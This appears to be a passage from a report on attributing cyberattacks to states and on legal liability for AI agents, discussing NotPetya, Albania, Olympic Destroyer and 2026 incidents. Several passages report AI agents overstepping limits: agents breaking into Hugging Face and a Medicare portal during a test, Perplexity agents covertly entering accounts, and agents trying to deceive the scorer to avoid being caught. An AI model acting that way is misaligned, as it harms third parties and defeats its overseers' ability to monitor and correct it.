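| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014 | US blamed North Korea | Similar code, servers and tools | US sanctions in 2015; charges in 2018 |
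| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 27 October 2017 (UK); 19 December 2017 (US) | UK, then US and others, blamed North Korea | Little from governments; companies had found shared code | US charges and sanctions in 2018; EU sanctions in 2020 |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 1 July 2017 (Ukraine); 15 February 2018 (UK, US) | Ukraine, then UK, US and others, blamed Russia | Very little until the charges of 2020 | US sanctions in 2018; EU sanctions and US charges in 2020 |
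| SolarWinds | Spring to December 2020 | 15 April 2021 | US, with allied support, blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service | Technical advisories on the service's methods | Sanctions; expulsion of ten diplomats; new security rules |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022 | EU, UK, US and others blamed Russia | Little from governments; Viasat and researchers had published technical accounts | Statements; satellite equipment for Ukraine |
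| Albania | 15 July 2022 | 7 September 2022 | Albania, supported by US and UK, blamed Iran | Microsoft's report a day later; a US advisory the same month | Break in diplomatic relations; US sanctions |
| Salt Typhoon | Public from autumn 2024; began years earlier | 25 October 2024; August 2025 | US blamed China-affiliated hackers; agencies from 13 countries later named three Chinese companies | A detailed technical advisory in 2025 | US sanctions and telecoms rules in January 2025 |

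Of these accusations, Estonia's came fastest and had the weakest evidence. In 2007 attackers flooded Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries with traffic after the government moved a Soviet war memorial. Within days the foreign minister said that some of the traffic came from internet addresses belonging to Russian government offices. Attackers usually send such floods from hijacked computers, so the addresses did not show who had ordered the attack. In September Estonia's defence minister acknowledged that he had no proof that the Russian government was involved.

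In later cases, governments generally waited longer, but not only because they needed more evidence. In January 2021, a few weeks after the SolarWinds intrusion was discovered, US agencies said it was "likely Russian in origin". The US formally accused Russia in April, under a new president, and imposed sanctions at the same time. In the Viasat case, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion. Russia was the obvious suspect, but governments took 75 days to accuse it jointly. The CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit, called the "consistent response by many governments" an important step in the practice of attribution, according to Infosecurity Magazine. France took about four weeks to blame Iran for the freezer sabotage of October 2026.

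Companies often publicly blame a state before governments do. The Internet Governance Project examined 58 incidents in which someone had publicly blamed a state. Private organisations alone did so in 38, governments alone in 13, and both in 7. Companies can publish a finding without expelling anyone or imposing sanctions, so they have less reason to wait than governments do.

### NotPetya: eight months to a joint accusation

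NotPetya spread through an update to a Ukrainian program for filing taxes. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files. Within hours it reached companies far from Ukraine, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later called it "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history", according to DW.

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within four days, but its allies took longer. A classified CIA report reached the same conclusion in November 2017, according to press accounts cited in Computer Weekly's *UK Foreign Office minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. SecurityWeek reports that the CIA had "high confidence" in this conclusion. At least one ally was therefore confident about three months before anyone outside Ukraine officially accused Russia. The governments seem to have used some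 of that time to agree on what to say, since Britain, Denmark and the United States all accused Russia on 15 February 2018 and Australia followed the next day.

Russia denied the charge. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NotPetya* lists the Russian oil company Rosneft among the suspected victims. Russia could still have been responsible, because NotPetya spread automatically between connected networks and its makers could have harmed Russian companies unintentionally.

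When governments issued the statements, they included almost no technical evidence and announced no new sanctions. A day earlier John Chipman, then head of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation, had complained that there was "still no effective response from the West", according to AFP's *UK blames Russian military for 'NotPetya' cyber-attack* (2018). Denmark's defence minister said the attack should "be compared with a military attack", Fox News reported, but no government responded with force. Insurers later cited Russia's role when they refused to pay for the damage, a dispute covered two sections later.

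The penalties came slowly. In March 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on Russian intelligence agencies and officers, partly because of NotPetya, and in June it added companies it believed had helped them. The European Union imposed sanctions on a unit of Russian military intelligence in July 2020. That October, more than three years after the attack, US prosecutors charged six officers of the same unit, none of whom has stood trial. The indictment described what each officer had allegedly done, so the public finally had a detailed claim to compare with other evidence.

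### Albania breaks off relations with Iran

On 15 July 2022, hackers began destroying data on Albanian government computers. The government had recently moved most public services online, and it shut down many of them to contain the damage. A group calling itself HomeLand Justice claimed the attack and published stolen documents. It also denounced the Mujahedeen-e-Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group that has a camp in Albania and was about to hold a conference there.

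Microsoft and the FBI helped Albania investigate. The intruders had entered through an unpatched flaw in Microsoft's document-sharing software about 14 months before they began wiping data, and had stolen email for much of that time. Microsoft found that the data-wiping program used the same licence key as a program from an earlier attack that the company had linked to Iran. It estimated that the wiping had affected less than 10% of its customer's systems.

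On 7 September, 54 days after the attack, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Albania was breaking off diplomatic relations with Iran and gave its embassy staff 24 hours to leave. No country is known to have broken off relations over a cyberattack before. The United States and Britain supported Albania's accusation the same day, and two days later the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister. Iran called the accusation baseless.

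Within days of the break in relations, hackers attacked the system that Albania's police use to record border crossings. The FBI and CISA judged that Iranian hackers had probably done it in retaliation for the break and the public blame. HomeLand Justice later claimed more attacks, including one on Albania's parliament in December 2023. Publicly blaming Iran had not deterred it and may have provoked further attacks.

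Albania also had unusually little to lose by cutting ties with Iran. It had little trade with Iran, had already expelled several Iranian diplomats in 2018 and 2020, and had NATO's protection. Few European countries could have cut all ties with China over Salt Typhoon and lost as little.

### What the tools can do

Officials can issue a statement of blame with little effort, and they can do so quickly because they do not have to prove its claims in court. Such a statement can help other potential victims if it includes indicators they can search for. The Salt Typhoon advisory of August 2025 included such indicators, unlike the NotPetya statements.

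To indict someone, prosecutors need evidence they can disclose, and they have to name people rather than a country. Accused officers usually stay in countries that will not extradite them, but they can no longer travel freely. An indictment also lets outsiders examine the government's case, although no court tests it unless a defendant appears.

Sanctions need less proof than a conviction, and they hurt companies that trade abroad more than they hurt soldiers with no foreign bank account. Governments have combined them with other measures against Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese security company. In September 2024 the FBI, with a court's permission, disrupted a network of hijacked devices that the company had controlled. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the company the following January. In autumn 2026 US and allied agencies named it again, saying it builds tools and hosts servers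 for hacking campaigns, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*. It is unclear how much of the activity they described took place after the sanctions; if much of it did, the sanctions had not put the company out of business.

Expulsions can remove spies who work under diplomatic cover, even if those spies had nothing to do with the hacking. The accused country usually expels diplomats in return. The United States expelled ten Russian diplomats in April 2021, partly over SolarWinds, and Russia expelled ten Americans. A country that breaks off relations completely, as Albania did, has nobody left to expel after the next attack.

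Counter-operations, such as the one against Integrity Tech's network, can interrupt an attack directly. But the attacker may rebuild, and many of the hijacked machines belong to innocent people. In 2026 President Trump ordered a programme that lets vetted US companies carry out such operations against foreign criminal groups under government supervision. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs* reports that supervisors may not approve operations likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company could still attack a foreign state by mistaking the state's servers for a criminal group's.

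Some governments send emergency aid to the victim. A team from US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence force, helped Albania search its networks for Iranian intruders, and the United States sent Ukraine satellite phones and data terminals. Governments can also require better defences. After SolarWinds, the White House ordered federal agencies to keep much more detailed logs. More than a dozen agencies had failed to meet the most basic requirements by August 2023, according to FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging tactic*. In May 2026 the Trump administration replaced the order with one that lets agencies concentrate on their most important logs, because storing so much data had been costly and difficult. TechTarget's *News brief* reported that the rules for US telephone companies that followed Salt Typhoon lasted less than a year before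 the regulator voted two to one to scrap them.

### Two first readings that were wrong

Any tool a government uses against an attacker can do harm if the government has misidentified the attacker. In February 1998 intruders broke into unclassified US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen, and officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the US deployment. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise, after the Solaris operating system on the affected machines.

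About three weeks later the FBI searched the homes of two teenagers in California. A slightly older teenager in Israel had been coaching them. They had used a well-known flaw that already had a patch available, and the Emirati provider had only relayed their traffic. The timing had made Iraq a plausible suspect, and the route of the traffic seemed to confirm it. If the United States had retaliated in the first week, it would have punished Iraq for an attack by three teenagers.

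Unlike the Solar Sunrise hackers, who had not tried to impersonate Iraq twenty years earlier, the makers of Olympic Destroyer worked hard to look like somebody else. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, their program disabled the organisers' website, wireless internet and other systems. Researchers soon found features that seemed to point to North Korea, China or Russia. The most striking was a record of the tools used to build the program, which Microsoft's software adds automatically. This record exactly matched the one in a program by Lazarus, a North Korean group.

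Researchers at Kaspersky checked whether the record matched the program it was attached to. The record listed a set of programming tools from the 1990s, but parts of the code could only have come from a much newer set. Somebody had copied the record from the North Korean program. A researcher at FireEye later traced the attackers' web addresses to one listed in an FBI alert about intrusions into US state election systems in 2016. In October 2020 US prosecutors blamed the attack on the same Russian unit that was blamed for NotPetya. Russia also had a motive, because the International Olympic Committee had barred its national team over doping.

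The forgery failed because its author changed one clue but left another that contradicted it. An AI agent could check a forgery for such contradictions before using it, which would make a false trail easier to lay and harder to expose. The servers used to prepare the attack could still help investigators identify the forger, as they did in 2018.

### Whether blame changes behaviour

Some governments believe that public attribution deters attacks. The Dutch defence ministry argues in its cyber strategy, as quoted by Egloff and Smeets, that a state that others hold accountable "will make a different assessment" from an attacker who can remain anonymous. This assumes that the attacker cares about its reputation or expects further costs.

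The best evidence that public blame changes a state's behaviour comes from China. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing American companies' secrets. In September 2015, with Washington threatening sanctions, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for its companies' benefit. FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by the China-based groups it followed had fallen sharply since mid-2014. But Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corrupt officials in those years, and either could have reduced freelance hacking. By late 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The episode suggests that blame may work for a time if it comes with a credible threat and a narrow demand, but we can learn little from it about blame alone.

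Most other cases are discouraging. OODA Loop (2024), a trade publication, cites Iranian interference in US elections, Chinese intrusions into infrastructure and Russian ransomware as evidence that attribution is no longer effective. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said in late 2025 that efforts to deter such attacks had failed, according to TechTarget. The Strategist, published by an Australian research institute, compares naming a hacker to a law that punishes arson only with publicity, which some arsonists might enjoy.

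Continued attacks don't prove that blame had no effect, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Governments also tend to name the most persistent attackers, who are the least likely to stop. And if a state cancels an operation because it was accused, outsiders will probably never hear of it. Any attempt to measure deterrence has these problems, so the research can rule out a large and obvious effect but not a small one.

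Blame may also work more slowly, by establishing what states regard as unacceptable. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* makes this argument using data on official accusations from 2000 to 2023 and the example of Albania. Such data can show that governments accuse one another more often, but not that the accused behave better. The attacks on Albania continued, which weakens the example. Still, several governments treated the destruction of a country's public services as deserving a penalty, and that may be the start of a shared expectation.

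### The case for staying silent

A government that knows who attacked it may have good reasons to keep quiet. Attackers who learn how investigators found them can change their methods and remove the investigators' access. An accusation also creates pressure to act, and a government that names a culprit and does nothing may look weaker than one that said nothing. It may also want to protect a trade negotiation or a prisoner exchange. If the attack was ordinary espionage, the government may be spying on the other state in much the same way.

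Staying silent also has drawbacks. Other potential victims receive no warning, and the public cannot judge whether its government is responding sensibly. The secret may leak anyway. In 2026, unnamed officials pointed to China in the press over suspected breaches at US agencies. Beijing could deny the accusation, but nobody else had any evidence to check.

A contributor to RUSI, a British defence research institute, proposes a middle course in which Britain would say publicly that certain actors were behind an activity, that it was causing harm and that the government was responding, without claiming that a state was legally responsible. Companies and allies could then act against the attackers' servers and suppliers. The proposal is also attractive for AI cases, which the contributor may not have had in mind, because a government could use the same wording for a company whose AI agents had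 broken into a ministry.

### Which tools need a culprit

Indictments, sanctions and expulsions require a person, company or state with something to lose. They suit attacks like the ARTEX campaigns, in which people chose the targets, if investigators can find those people. They are less suited to an attack that an AI agent carries out without instructions. A government could fine or prosecute the agent's operator if the law allowed it, but it would make little sense to expel diplomats over an accident at a private company unless their government had refused to help stop it.

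Governments need to identify the attacker for only some public statements and counter-operations. A warning with good indicators helps defenders even if it doesn't name the attacker. To shut down a server, a government needs to know where it is and whether the shutdown will hurt bystanders, but not who rented it. Emergency aid, repairs and rules on logging don't depend on knowing the attacker either, and would have been equally useful in 1998 whether the attacker was Iraq or three teenagers.

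None of the tools was designed to deter an AI agent. When the agents that attacked Hugging Face risked being caught, they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, so threatening such agents with punishment might only teach them to hide better.

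## Who is legally responsible for what an AI system does

Nobody can sue an AI agent or put it on trial. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that in most countries only a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a company, can be liable. International law mainly binds states, and international criminal courts try human beings. When an agent does harm, lawyers therefore ask which state, company or person is legally responsible.

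To hold a state responsible, governments have to show that the act counts as the state's own (legal attribution) and that it broke a duty the state owed to another country. AI agents can complicate both.

### When an act counts as a state's own

The main rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty. However, *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European lawyers, describes the articles on attribution as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

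Under Article 4, anything an organ of the state, such as an army or an intelligence agency, does in an official capacity is an act of the state. Under Article 7, this remains true when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys orders. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without permission. The state would not be responsible for an officer who hacked purely for private gain.

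Article 5 extends the same treatment to outside bodies that the law empowers to use governmental authority. These could include a private security firm that a government hires to defend national networks.

Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Funding hackers, giving them tools or letting them live undisturbed is not enough to make a state responsible for their acts under this article.

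Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own, not conduct it merely approves of. As far as the International Court of Justice (ICJ) could tell, the militants who seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 acted without orders. Iran's leaders then endorsed the seizure and decided to keep the hostages, which made it Iran's act.

If France is right that Shahid Kaveh sabotaged the freezers, the sabotage is attributable to Iran under Article 4, because the unit belongs to the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Most hackers with looser ties to a government fall under Article 8, and lawyers have argued for decades about how much state control it requires.

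### How much control is enough

In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for crimes by the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that even financing, organising and equipping the rebels, selecting their targets and planning their operations would not make the crimes American acts. For that, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed the crimes.

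The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a looser view in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It considered a state's "overall control" of an organised armed group sufficient. A state has overall control if it supports the group, for example with money or training, and helps plan its activities in general, even if it does not direct each operation.

In 2007, the ICJ kept to the effective control test in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It accepted that the looser test might help to decide whether a war was international, the question in Tadić's case, but considered it too broad for holding a state responsible. The court therefore did not hold Serbia responsible for the killings at Srebrenica, but found that Serbia had broken its own duty to prevent genocide.

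Suppose an intelligence service pays a hacking group, supplies it with AI agents and discusses general aims with it, but lets the group choose its victims. The service's government might be legally responsible for all the break-ins under the overall control test, but under the effective control test it would be responsible only for operations it controlled from start to finish and could have stopped.

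Chen and colleagues report that most courts and scholars, along with governments including the Netherlands and Norway, favour the effective control test. Critics object that a state can arrange its dealings with hackers to stay just below this threshold. The looser test would also miss some hackers, because it applies to organised armed groups and many hackers don't belong to one. CrowdStrike's label "China-nexus" would not by itself satisfy either test.

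If a state agency runs the AI agents that private hackers use, its effective control could be easier to establish, because it could watch every step and halt any operation. States can rarely do this with human proxies. The agency's logs would be the best proof, but outsiders would seldom see them.

### Four kinds of agent

An army's cyber command might tell an AI agent to map a rival's radar network, but the agent exceeds its orders and disables a hospital's computers in a third country. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), Article 4 applies directly, whatever carried out the individual action. The cyber command is an organ of the state and the agent is its equipment, like a missile that goes off course, so the agent does not have to be an organ itself. The government cannot escape responsibility by showing that nobody chose the hospital as a target.

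Identifying which duty the government broke is harder. The Commission's articles do not generally require intent for a state to be responsible, but particular rules may. The ban on coercive interference in another country's affairs probably does, so it probably would not cover an accident. The victim could instead claim that its sovereignty was violated, but Britain, for one, does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace.

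A state's responsibility for a contractor's AI agent depends on the kind of contractor. President Trump's programme for vetted companies to attack foreign criminal groups seems to fall under Article 5, because the companies would be using coercive power under a presidential order. If one company's agent disabled a foreign state's servers by mistake, the United States would probably be responsible, even if the agent had exceeded its limits.

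A contractor without governmental authority falls under Article 8, where it matters whether the contractor disobeyed the state's instructions. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that a state which gives lawful instructions to private people does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The test is whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. This is difficult to judge if the contractor gave an AI agent a goal and let it choose the steps. Breaking into a mail server may be incidental to "find out what the ministry is planning", but hardly to "collect the ministry's press releases". A state that had effective control of the operation would remain responsible even if the contractor ignored particular instructions.

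**A private laboratory's uninstructed agent.** The conduct of such an agent is not attributable to a state. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and nobody has suggested that it was using governmental authority or following government instructions when its agents entered Hugging Face. A government does not become responsible for a company's conduct by regulating the company or buying its products. Article 11 would apply only if the government adopted the break-in as its own, which it has no reason to do.

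The rules might apply well to an open-weight agent if investigators knew who was operating it. The operator could be an army, a contractor or a student, and a different article would apply to each. Neither the model's country of origin nor the server's location settles who is responsible. A group of government experts at the UN wrote in 2015 that an operation's origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

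### The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

A state can also be responsible for what it failed to do. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The court said that every state has a duty not to knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

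This duty, which lawyers call due diligence, is attractive for AI cases because the victim has to show only that the state hosting the agent knew about the attack and did too little, not who ran the agent. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial restatement of the law by an international group of experts, applies the duty to cyber operations that have serious adverse consequences for another state. The experts expected a state to take all feasible measures to stop such operations, but most of them rejected a general duty to monitor networks for them.

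Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands say it does. Britain and Israel say that states' conduct has not yet established such a rule, and the United States has expressed similar doubts. The UN experts left the question open in their 2015 and 2021 reports. They wrote that states "should" not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but they listed this among voluntary norms. The European lawyers in Chen and colleagues' report maintain that a state must at least stop an ongoing wrongful operation.

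Even if the duty is binding, it may add little when the agent belongs to a private laboratory. OpenAI did not discover the access to Australia's Medicare portal until August, so the US government can hardly have known about it in June. The duty would be more useful against an agent that keeps running. A government could no longer claim ignorance once another government had told it that a server in its territory was attacking hospitals. But it would only have to do what it could, which might be very little for a poor country with few specialists.

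Chatham House (2026) lists due diligence among the rules relevant to hackers acting as state proxies, but warns that international law's power to constrain or punish them has important limits.

### When a victim may respond

Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take because another state has wronged it. Under Articles 49 to 53, the injured state must meet several conditions:

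- The target must be the state responsible for the wrongful act.
- The aim must be to make that state comply with its duties, not to punish it.
- The response must be proportionate, and as far as possible the injured state must be able to reverse it.
- It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- The injured state must normally first call on the other to comply, announce its decision and offer talks. It may take urgent measures to protect its rights before giving that notice.
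- It must stop once the other state complies.

If France has identified the attacker correctly, it might be able to justify disabling the Iranian servers behind the freezer attacks, provided they were still in use. Australia could not justify a similar operation against the US government over the Medicare portal unless the US had broken a duty of its own.

Many of the usual responses do not depend on these conditions. Albania was free to break off relations with Iran whether or not it could have proved its case in court, because no state has a duty to keep diplomats in another. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful steps retorsion.

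An injured state that cannot identify who is responsible may sometimes plead necessity. Under Article 25, it can break a duty if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, provided it does not seriously damage an essential interest of the other states concerned. Necessity might justify disabling a foreign server from which an unidentified agent was shutting down hospitals, but it would not justify disabling one to recover stolen research data.

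Governments are also interested in letting software respond to attacks. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* predicts that states will use autonomous cyber tools mainly in response to hostile operations. Urgency might excuse a state from giving notice before its tool responds, but the response must still target the state responsible for the attack. If the attacker had hijacked a server in a neutral country, an automatic response within seconds could harm a government that had done nothing wrong.

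### How certain a state must be

Courts use four rough levels of proof. Prima facie evidence is enough unless the other side rebuts it. A balance of probabilities means that a claim is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence means that it is highly probable, and proof beyond reasonable doubt means that there is no sensible alternative. The International Court of Justice has no single standard, but for charges as grave as genocide it has required evidence that is "fully conclusive".

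Chen and colleagues find that most lawyers support a sliding scale for cyber operations, on which a state needs stronger evidence for a more severe response. Attribution that depends on a chain of findings can easily fall short of the required standard. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that they have found the agent's operator, 90% sure that the operator belongs to a certain group, and 90% sure that a state controlled the group, with each later figure assuming that the earlier findings are right. The probability that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. That would satisfy the balance of probabilities but probably not a court that required clear and convincing evidence.

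States usually take countermeasures without a court ruling. The European lawyers in the group say that international law prescribes no particular standard of proof in such cases, but a state that blames the wrong country may itself have acted unlawfully. Their Chinese colleagues want a minimum threshold of evidence before a state responds this way, though they admit it may be hard to define. A third proposal would require a state to prove its innocence if an attack was launched from its infrastructure. The group found no basis for this in current law, and AI agents would make the rule especially harsh, since they can rent servers in many countries within minutes.

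The two teams also disagree about evidence that a state obtained illegally. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain had swept Albanian waters for mines without permission. The court condemned the operation but relied on what the sweep had found. The European team similarly thinks that, outside court, a state may use such evidence but must answer for how it got it. The Chinese team thinks that the principle of good faith should normally rule such evidence out. If the NSA's presence in North Korean networks was unlawful, which is debatable, the Chinese team's approach would have barred the United States from using what may have been its best evidence in the Sony case.

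### Why states do not accept a duty to publish evidence

The UN experts said in 2015 and again in 2021 that accusations against states "should be substantiated", but did not say to whom or how fully. According to Chen and colleagues, no government that has published its position on the subject accepts a legal duty to disclose its evidence, although Russia has said that states should not accuse others publicly without technical evidence.

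A legal duty to disclose evidence would make it harder for governments to protect their sources. An accused state could also dispute a correct accusation by complaining that the evidence was incomplete, and a justified response might become unlawful just because some evidence was withheld. Germany prefers to treat disclosure as a choice that can make an accusation more credible.

The Chinese team argues that secret evidence raises the risk of error. The argument is sound, though China has an interest in it because China is often the accused. Outside researchers exposed the false trail in Olympic Destroyer because they could examine the program themselves. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar domestic problem, in which a government could hold all the evidence that international law requires and show none of it to its own parliament.

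### Whether the existing rules are enough

Many recent writers think AI does not require new attribution rules. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* finds that the core legal issues are the same as for other cyber operations, though unpredictable tools make violations more likely. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that scholars have made the problem look harder than it is by relying on Article 8 and its control tests. If a military fields the system, the decisive human act is the decision to deploy it, and Article 4 already covers that.

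Others see a gap in the law. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) examines harmful effects that are hard to explain by what a human intended. It suggests that the law may move towards objective standards based on an operation's effects, what caused them, and whether someone could reasonably have foreseen them. *Responsabilidad internacional del Estado ante armas autónomas y ciberoperaciones* (2026) would examine a state's conduct throughout the design, deployment and use of a system. This could make it easier to hold a state responsible for failures long before the harm, such as inadequate testing.

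The two sides are partly answering different questions. Article 4 is a convincing basis for holding a state responsible for its military's agent, and a state should not be able to avoid responsibility by automating its attacks. Article 4 does not settle whether an unintended act broke a rule, and considering whether the act was foreseeable would help settle that. Neither approach makes a government responsible for a private laboratory or identifies an unknown operator.

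Many states must carry out a legal review before they use a new weapon, and they could use these reviews to reduce the uncertainty about their own tools. No state has publicly disclosed such a review of an AI cyber tool, according to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*.

### Criminal liability

A person who orders an agent to break into a bank has the intent the crime requires, even if the agent chooses the method. The hacker who used ARTEX against South Korean banks could not defend himself by blaming the software. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody ordered the break-in.

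The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. Some offences under the statute require only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. No court has decided how to establish intent when a program caused the intrusion, according to law firms cited in The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. The closest ruling came on 5 August 2026, when a US appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed in a claim under the statute against Perplexity, whose agents had covertly entered customers' private Amazon accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling gives little guidance on an agent that picks its own target.

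In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore civil case over cryptocurrency trades that software had made at absurd prices, the court asked what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the software. This approach worked because the program always did the same thing in the same circumstances. An AI agent's developer may never have considered the act in question, in which case the court would find no relevant knowledge or intent.

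Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that prosecutors would succeed in a case like OpenAI's. He told AFP that the company would have to be at least reckless, meaning substantially certain that the crime would occur, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. FBI Director Kash Patel seemed to set an even higher bar in September, one that would leave careless laboratories at little risk of FBI action. He told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models for the purpose of committing crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026).

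### Company liability

Victims have a better chance in a civil court, where they need less proof and do not always have to show intent. In the United States they would probably sue for negligence, which means showing that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm and that this failure injured them.

The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs does not cover AI agents, because an agent is not an employee and has no legal duties of its own to break. Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, however carefully the company had hired and trained that person.

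Weil, writing within days of OpenAI's disclosure, thought negligence might be hard to prove because it was unclear that weakening the safeguards for a test had been unreasonable. OpenAI later published evidence that strengthens the case for negligence, most importantly that its staff decided on 27 June to let the test continue despite a security alert. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue, so a court may never consider this evidence. Later defendants will find it harder to claim surprise, since several companies have now disclosed similar incidents.

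Since January 2026, California's law AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). The victim must still prove the rest of the case. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a panel of legal experts in England concluded in July 2026 that private law can generally deal with accidental harm from AI. The panel left open how to treat agents that work autonomously through many steps, and how to divide blame when several AI systems contribute to the damage.

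Dividing the blame is already a practical problem. Meta said that Irregular, an outside company testing one of Meta's models, had accidentally given the model internet access. A victim might sue both companies, which might then sue each other.

Scholars disagree about how much the law should change. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven thinks it needs only targeted refinements. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps, especially for model developers. Reed (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, traces the difficulty to an assumption that people control the technology they use and can therefore be held responsible for it.

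Weil proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. He compares AI developers to keepers of wild animals. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, also compared a rogue model to a tiger when he spoke to the Los Angeles Times, but he would blame an owner who had failed to lock the cage, while Weil would make the owner pay even if the cage had a good lock. Under Weil's rule, victims would no longer have to prove what reasonable care means for a technology its makers do not fully understand, using records that only the makers have. They would still have to identify whose system caused the harm.

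## When a series of attacks becomes a conflict with a name

A court can decide who pays for one break-in without deciding whether the country is at war. But if AI attacks go on for weeks and people die, the government also has to decide what to call the attacks as a whole. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have called a series of AI attacks an armed conflict. Under present law, a government could hardly justify that name unless a state or an organised group of people was behind the attacks.

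### Labels, legal terms and declarations

Security analysts give suspected groups provisional labels, such as UNC2452, which have no legal effect. Specialists have also named a period, calling the wave of incidents in autumn 2026 "Black October", according to Ta Nea (2026), a Greek newspaper that cites The Guardian. The name covers both the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and the European government websites that officials took offline as a precaution because of the PHP flaws, so it is not evidence of a single campaign.

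A legal classification applies a term that treaties and courts have defined, such as "armed attack". Whether the term applies depends on the facts, so a government that uses it can be wrong.

A political declaration is a leader's statement that the country is at war or in an emergency. In many countries, declaring an emergency gives the government extra money and powers even if it hasn't determined who attacked. In August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over the security of the high-voltage electricity grid, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). President Obama declared one over foreign hacking in 2015, and his successors kept renewing it. Neither declaration put the United States at war.

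Officials described the attacks of November 2026 in modest terms. The European Commission spoke of "an AI generated cyber campaign" and Canada's foreign minister spoke of a "breach", according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reported that Canada did not name an attacker or link its case to those in Britain and the EU.

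### When an attack justifies self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, and Article 51 permits self-defence after an armed attack. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, distinguished by their "scale and effects", are armed attacks. The United States disagrees and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. In 1996 the court added that the Charter's rules apply whatever weapon a state uses, so hacking a dam's controls to open it could be an armed attack, just as bombing the dam could.

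The *Tallinn Manual* treats a cyber operation as an armed attack if it kills or seriously injures a number of people or causes significant physical damage. It records disagreement about operations that do only economic harm, such as crashing a major stock exchange. France said in 2019 that considerable economic damage could be enough. The freezer sabotage of October 2026, which spoiled food and caused at least 15 fires, probably fell far below even that threshold.

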